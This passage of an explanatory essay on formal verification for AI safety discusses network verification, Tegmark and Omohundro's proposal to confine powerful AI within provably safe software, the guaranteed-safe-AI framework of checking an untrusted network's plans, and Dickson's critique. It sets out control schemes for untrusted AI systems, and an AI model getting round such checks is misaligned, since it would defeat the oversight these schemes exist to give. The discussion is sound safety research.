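Software is also easier to repair than a neural network. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed and prepared fixes for them. If a proof fails because the code is wrong, the prover can add a missing check and try again. A counterexample to a network's robustness doesn't identify a faulty line to fix. Developers can retrain the network, but that changes many weights, so the old proofs no longer apply.

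AI systems might still find structure that today's verifiers miss. In the tent network, two simple facts about pairs of neurons prove the exact maximum without any splits. A prover that found such facts in large networks could avoid an enormous search. It is not known whether trained networks contain enough of them, and success on code is little evidence either way.

### Proving something other than the network

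Some researchers still aim to verify large networks directly. *ZonoGPT*, a September 2026 paper from the developers of NeuralSAT, has the stated aim of working towards the verification of large GPT models. But the best-known proposals for provably safe AI do not depend on verifying the largest networks directly.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that powerful AI should run only within software and hardware that provably meet human requirements. They are optimistic mainly because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. An untrusted AI system can search for the proof, and a small, trusted program can check it. They also proposed extracting what a network has learned and turning it into ordinary code.

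Tegmark has since made that second idea central. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he proposes not deploying the most powerful networks. People would instead use them to discover algorithms and knowledge, which the networks would then write as formally verified software. He conjectures that the share of its knowledge a mind can express as code grows with intelligence, pointing out that cats can express none of theirs and people a modest part.

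If the conjecture is right, the size of the network no longer matters, because only the extracted program needs a proof. The difficulty is with abilities that can't be extracted. Programmers never managed to write rules for recognising a bell pepper in a photograph that worked as well as a trained network, so networks took over the task. A verified replacement for such an ability might be much worse than the original, or might itself be a network. AI systems' recent success at writing proofs makes the last step of Tegmark's plan more plausible, but it doesn't show that the extraction will work.

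*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that, according to the model, the AI system's behaviour leads only to acceptable outcomes. One way to apply this is to check each plan before anyone carries it out. A huge network could then propose the plans without being verified itself. For example, a network might design a schedule for a power grid, and a verifier would prove that the schedule never overloads a line in a model of the grid.

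Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the main reply to these hopes. Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, while the most important dangers are physical. A proof that an AI system will not cause a pandemic would need an accurate model of human biology and detailed measurements of the world's current state, and nobody has either. This objection is weaker for a power grid, which engineers designed and can measure, than for biology or human society.

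Making proofs easier to produce does not answer the objection. The formal-methods company Galois, in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, expects AI to make verifying software practical at scale, and the 123 libraries support that. But Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who also work in formal methods, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck is now writing the specification and choosing the right model. The library proofs have such limits too. They assume a model of one type of processor, RISC-V, and of the Linux operating system, and they do not cover files larger than 64 MB.
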